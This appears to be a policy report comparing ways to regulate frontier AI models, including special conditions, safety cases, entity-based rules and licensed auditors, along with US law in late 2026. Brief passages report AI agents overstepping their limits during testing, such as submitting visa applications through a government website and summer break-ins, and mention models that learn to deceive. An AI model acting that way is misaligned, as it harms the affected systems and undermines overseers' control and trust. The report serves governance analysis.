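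Salvador assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every one to two years, based on OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 (2019, 2020 and 2023) and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3 (2023 and 2024). He might say that Opus 5.5 belongs to the same generation as Opus 5. That could reduce drafting, since an update with no new ability might not need a new condition, but the agency would still have to check that the update had no new ability. He also expects reviews to get faster with experience, and cites the FDA, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But 11 months is still more than five times the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

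### Ways to save time

A regulator could settle the conditions for each level of ability before any model reached it, and take comments when no developer was waiting to release a model. The draft for Astra could become the standard text for any model that can attack well-defended systems without help. The conditions would apply as soon as a developer's tests showed that a model had reached the level. This would probably save the most time, and it would let outsiders comment while the conditions could still be changed.

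The regulator might prepare for the wrong things. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, Amodei warns that when requirements are fixed in a list, those that turn out to matter little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He adds that a company can change its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping the advance conditions broad and updating the tests, as the FAA has done for aircraft cybersecurity, but it would still need the ordinary procedure for unforeseen abilities.

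For those, it could issue the condition first and take comments afterwards, as the FAA did in 2007 for the same battery technology. On June 15, one day after comments closed on the 787 proposal, the FAA published final conditions for lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 777-300ER and requested comments on them. It published the final conditions for the 787 almost four months later.

Comments that arrive after a condition takes effect are less useful for AI than for aircraft. The FAA can often correct a condition while the manufacturer is still testing, before any passenger boards the airplane, but a frontier model may reach millions of users on the day its condition takes effect. With a 45-day comment period and 60 days between models, the regulator would have about two weeks to change the rules for a model before the next one replaced it. The comments would still help, but mostly by improving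 the conditions for later models. Little would stop the regulator from taking comments late every time, because almost every AI release could meet a test like the FAA's exception for delayed deliveries.

Finally, a condition could apply to a family of models. FAA special conditions already work partly this way. In 2012, the FAA issued one set of conditions on side-facing seats with inflatable lapbelts for the whole Boeing 787 series. In 2006, when it proposed conditions for seats with large non-metallic panels on the Boeing 737, it also said that it expected such seats on other models and would require special conditions for all of them. The final conditions for the 737 came out 243 days after the proposal, but later applicants knew roughly what to expect.

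A regulator would have to decide which AI models belong to the same family. Names are a poor guide, because developers choose them and a small change in version number can come with a large change in ability. The condition could cover every model that a developer builds from the same base, as long as none reaches a higher level of risk. The developer would test each new version to show that the old conditions were still enough.

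If the regulator extended the condition to every developer's models, it would be writing a general rule, and would normally have to go through the notice and comment process from which special conditions are exempt. This may be why the FAA issued separate conditions for the 737 and the 787 even after announcing that it would treat all the seats with large panels alike.

A regulator could combine these approaches by writing conditions in advance for each level of ability, applying them to families of models, and issuing conditions before taking comment only in unexpected cases. Drafting would then take little of the time between releases, but testing would still take much of it. The European code suggests 20 business days for most outside evaluations, which is nearly half of the 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the regulator would still have to read the results.

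## Other ways to fit rules to frontier AI

A regulator that wrote special conditions for frontier models would have to keep writing them for as long as developers kept building models with new abilities. Other proposals would adapt something else, such as the developer's own safety argument or the duties of the largest companies. Researchers developed several of these proposals in 2024 and 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of them, although members had put some into bills. Six companies had by then promised the White House to hire outside auditors.

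In the table, the last column assumes that a US agency would follow its usual procedure for making rules.

| Approach | What it adapts | Who decides what is safe enough | Where the public can comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | The argument for one system | A regulator, after an independent review | On the regulator's guidance, but not normally on a particular case |
| Principles first | How specific each requirement is | The developer at first, under supervision, and later the regulator | On the principles, and again when they become rules |
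| Company-based rules | Duties for a few large developers | The agency that supervises them | On the law's detailed regulations |
| Existing regulators | Rules for one use | The agency in charge of that field | Depends on the agency |
| Approved private auditors | The review of one company's safety plan | The auditor, within limits that the government sets | On the standards for audits and auditors |

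### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues that its system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer chooses the evidence itself, whereas in aircraft certification the regulator writes a requirement and the manufacturer shows that the design meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators could use safety cases for frontier models. An independent reviewer would check the argument, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and a regulator could then decide whether to allow release.

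The method developed in response to accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Critics thought fixed design rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power and rail must now approve a safety case before granting a licence.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer must show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million a year. It argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with evaluations, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much the model might improve with better tools. The case expires once the improvement exceeds a stated margin.

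No test could directly measure a risk that small, so the sketch depends on the model being unable to cause the harm. The same argument would fail for the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at its highest risk level. OpenAI would have to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough, but Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

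They do not claim that safety cases are always better than precise rules. They list six conditions that favour them:

- Experts have little confidence about which precise actions would reduce the risk enough.
- Changing a rule is slow and difficult.
- Developers know much more than the regulator.
- The activity is very risky.
- The requirement covers only a few developers.
- Those developers can afford the cost and the legal uncertainty.

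Buhl and colleagues thought that frontier AI was likely to meet the conditions on precise actions, knowledge and the number of developers. They called high risk only "possible", because experts disagreed about it. OpenAI's rating of Astra has made it easier to accept that frontier AI meets that condition too.

Some safety engineers argue that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. The 787's battery partly supports the critics, because the FAA accepted a weak argument from Boeing. Supporters could reply that a safety case would have shown a competent reviewer what the argument assumed.

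That reply holds if there are enough competent reviewers. If ten developers each released a model every 60 days, the regulator would have about 60 cases a year to judge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has a budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, an argument for mandatory testing by the think tank Third Way. If CAISI did nothing else, it could spend about $250,000 per case.

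The public would also find it harder to check the regulator's work. Precise rules are normally public and fairly short, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish their review guidance, explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves.

### Principles first, rules later

A legislature can set requirements anywhere between broad principles and precise rules, and can change them later. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe a scale that runs from a requirement that frontier AI be "safe and secure" to a requirement to evaluate every model by a set protocol. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that does not yet know what works, but they leave developers less certain about what the law requires and are harder to enforce.

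They recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them. Governments should urgently build up their own expertise, and the requirements should probably become more specific over time. Some requirements can also be more specific than others. The European code, for example, already sets exact deadlines for reporting incidents but lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable.

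The advice depends on seven assumptions. One is that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but another is that their incentives do not match the public interest. Together, these make the oversight very important, because without it a principle lets developers decide what the law means.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is an example of principles without a regulator to enforce them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document signed by executives of six companies. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

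The accord has since become a little more specific. On December 3, officials met the six companies, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced these dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place |
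| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for the board committee to have met |

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would presumably check, which the companies write themselves. A deadline makes it easier to see whether a company has done something, but nobody outside the company has yet defined what doing it well means.

The specific rules might also take as long as the FAA's rule on aircraft cybersecurity, or never arrive. Schuett and colleagues would answer that a regulator that builds expertise can tighten one requirement at a time, without waiting for a complete code. Congress could make this more likely by setting a deadline for the regulator to review each principle.

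### Rules for the company instead of the model

The European Union and most US proposals use training computation to determine which models to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this test is already failing and that the law should apply to companies. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

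Their main example is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced its o1 models. These models perform better when given more computing time to answer a question, but a threshold based on training does not count that computing. The small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

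Even counting training computation is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computation another model used to produce training data, and whether to count a failed run that the developer restarted. States might decide differently, so the same model could need approval in one and not in another.

A threshold based on a dangerous ability would avoid the counting but give developers a reason not to look for the ability, because finding it would bring them under regulation. Writing special conditions in advance for each level of ability has the same problem. A regulator would have to require tests from every developer that might reach the level, which again means deciding which companies to cover.

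Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships, but they supervise the bank itself because an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system faces new attacks all the time, and some of the risks have little to do with any one model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. This approach also suits the summer's break-ins during testing, since a company's duties would not depend on whether it had released the model.

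A spending threshold would miss a company that spends less and still builds something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that developing frontier systems costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, that regulators have little expertise to spare, and that legislators can track company spending more easily than changes in the technology. This is convincing for the first company to build a new ability, but less so for companies that copy it later at a fraction of the cost. Those companies would still need some other rule.

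The idea has gained some support. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommended in May that the government target developers, because a system's abilities now come from models, the software around them and computing power together. Anthropic's legislative proposal added a financial test to a computation threshold. So did Utah's HB 286, which would have put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill cleared a committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

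Ball and Ramakrishnan propose which companies to regulate but deliberately leave those companies' duties open. Their proposal could be combined with light reporting rules or with a requirement to get approval for each model.

### Existing regulators

Many everyday uses of AI already have a regulator. The FDA reviews medical software, NHTSA handles driverless cars, and the FAA would deal with AI in an aircraft. Each knows its field, can compare an AI product with a conventional one, and has legal powers today. Google's president of global affairs proposes adapting existing laws for widely used applications and keeping a separate system for the most advanced models (Walker, 2026).

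The public's chance to comment depends on which agency is in charge, and is smaller at the FDA than at the FAA or NHTSA.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some risks cannot be dealt with at the point of use. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a hospital or bank that buys it generally cannot detect this. They also warn that laws on uses can be more burdensome than laws on models. Their example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to services or jobs. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment of the platform's algorithm.

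The Texas example is weaker evidence against the regulators in this report, which deal with particular products. The bigger problem is that some uses of AI fall between these regulators. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). No sector regulator approves AI systems for use on visa websites, and the agents were not a product for sale.

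Supporters can reply that general laws fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A White House task force is studying how existing liability laws could make AI companies pay for wrongdoing. Its head, Jay Clayton, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". Liability may encourage companies to be careful, but it applies after the damage is done, so it is a poor fit for the worst risks.

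### Approved private auditors

If the government lacks the staff to judge every developer, it could license others to do so. The main federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, it would license "independent verification organizations" to assess whether a very large developer's safety framework would be adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed.

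The frameworks can therefore differ, while the law leaves out technical detail that would soon be out of date. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of a similar plan argued in June 2026 that these organisations would have the expertise to tell whether a company's safety practices were "real and effective". In Google's milder version, an industry-backed body under federal oversight would set the standards, and the audits would be voluntary.

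An auditor whose income depends on the companies it audits has a reason to be lenient, and companies can look for the most lenient auditor. If Salvador is right that there would be too little work to support competing private regulators, the government might also hesitate to withdraw an auditor's licence, because that could leave developers with nobody to audit them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must set the standards and keep the final say, and that developers may contribute expertise but not write the rules that bind them. Since there is not yet a market of independent auditors, the government should do the first assessments itself and gradually hand the work over to private auditors. These auditors would need government approval, and the government would have to be able to act if they failed.

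Americans for Responsible Innovation published its full plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The plan adds that standards may never fall below a level already set. If a threat develops faster than the standards, the government could use an emergency power, subject to prompt court review.

These conditions deal with the conflict of interest fairly well, but they bring back the staffing problem that private auditors were meant to solve. They also go further than the FRONTIER Act as King describes it. The bill would let a licensed auditor judge whether a framework is adequate, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to define "adequate" first. A good argument for a government definition is that the public could comment on it before any company had to meet it.

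### US law at the end of 2026

As of December 2, 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier models, but Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in the summer that none of these laws required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. OpenAI's federal plan would write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

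The federal government has been making decisions about single models. After its June directive against Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which Americans for Responsible Innovation called a de facto licensing scheme. Developers can also voluntarily submit models to CAISI for testing. Third Way calls the result "opaque and ad hoc". This is the least attractive form of case-by-case regulation, because the government acted on individual products without first publishing a standard or asking for comments. The FAA does both, even when it is in a hurry.

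The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Much of the argument over the bill concerns the states. A June draft by the same two members would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft also did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the block. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That worry is reasonable, since a developer releasing a model every 60 days would release 18 in that time.

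The version introduced on July 23 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive. Industry groups want one national standard because companies that operate nationwide must otherwise follow many different laws. A federal minimum is probably better for a technology that changes this fast, since states can respond to new risks without waiting for Congress. But someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is hard to judge when a law is stricter on audits but weaker on reporting.

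Trahan's revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 most bills need, and President Trump can veto what passes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models, which is closer to certification.

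The White House task force may produce something sooner. It has 120 days from October 4 to report, so its deadline is February 1, 2027. Clayton said it was considering mandatory incident reporting. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The consultation may be useful, but the task force would not have to publish a draft or answer comments, which an agency normally must do when making a rule.

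### One new model in 60 days

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model 60 days after its last one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5. On day 30, tests show that the new model can break into well-defended systems without help, which the old one could not do.

With a safety case, the developer could no longer argue that its model lacks the ability, and would have to show that its safeguards work. The European code suggests 20 business days for an outside evaluation, which is four weeks. That would leave the regulator two days to read the results, so it would have to delay the release or rush the approval. The developer could save some time by preparing its argument about safeguards in advance, but the tests would still have to use the new model.

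Under broad principles, nobody has to write anything new. The developer decides what "safe and secure" requires for this ability and can probably release the model on day 60. If the regulator has inspectors in the company, it may object before the release. Otherwise, it will judge the decision afterwards.

Company-based rules would apply on day 30, and even before training began. If the law included such duties, the company would have to protect the model from theft and control how staff used it. Whether the company could release the model would depend on what else Congress had put in the law.

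Sector regulators would have no role until somebody used the model in a product they regulate. The FDA could require a medical device maker to retest its device with the new model, while the same model remained available to anyone who wanted to attack a hospital's network.

The auditor under the FRONTIER Act would check the developer's framework. If the framework already set out adequate safeguards for this ability, the developer could follow it and release the model on time. If it did not, the developer would need to revise it, and the auditor might have only 30 days to assess a type of safeguard it had never seen. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's conditions, the model itself would also have to pass testing before release. If the danger were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power on day 30 to stop the developer from running the model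 even on its own computers.
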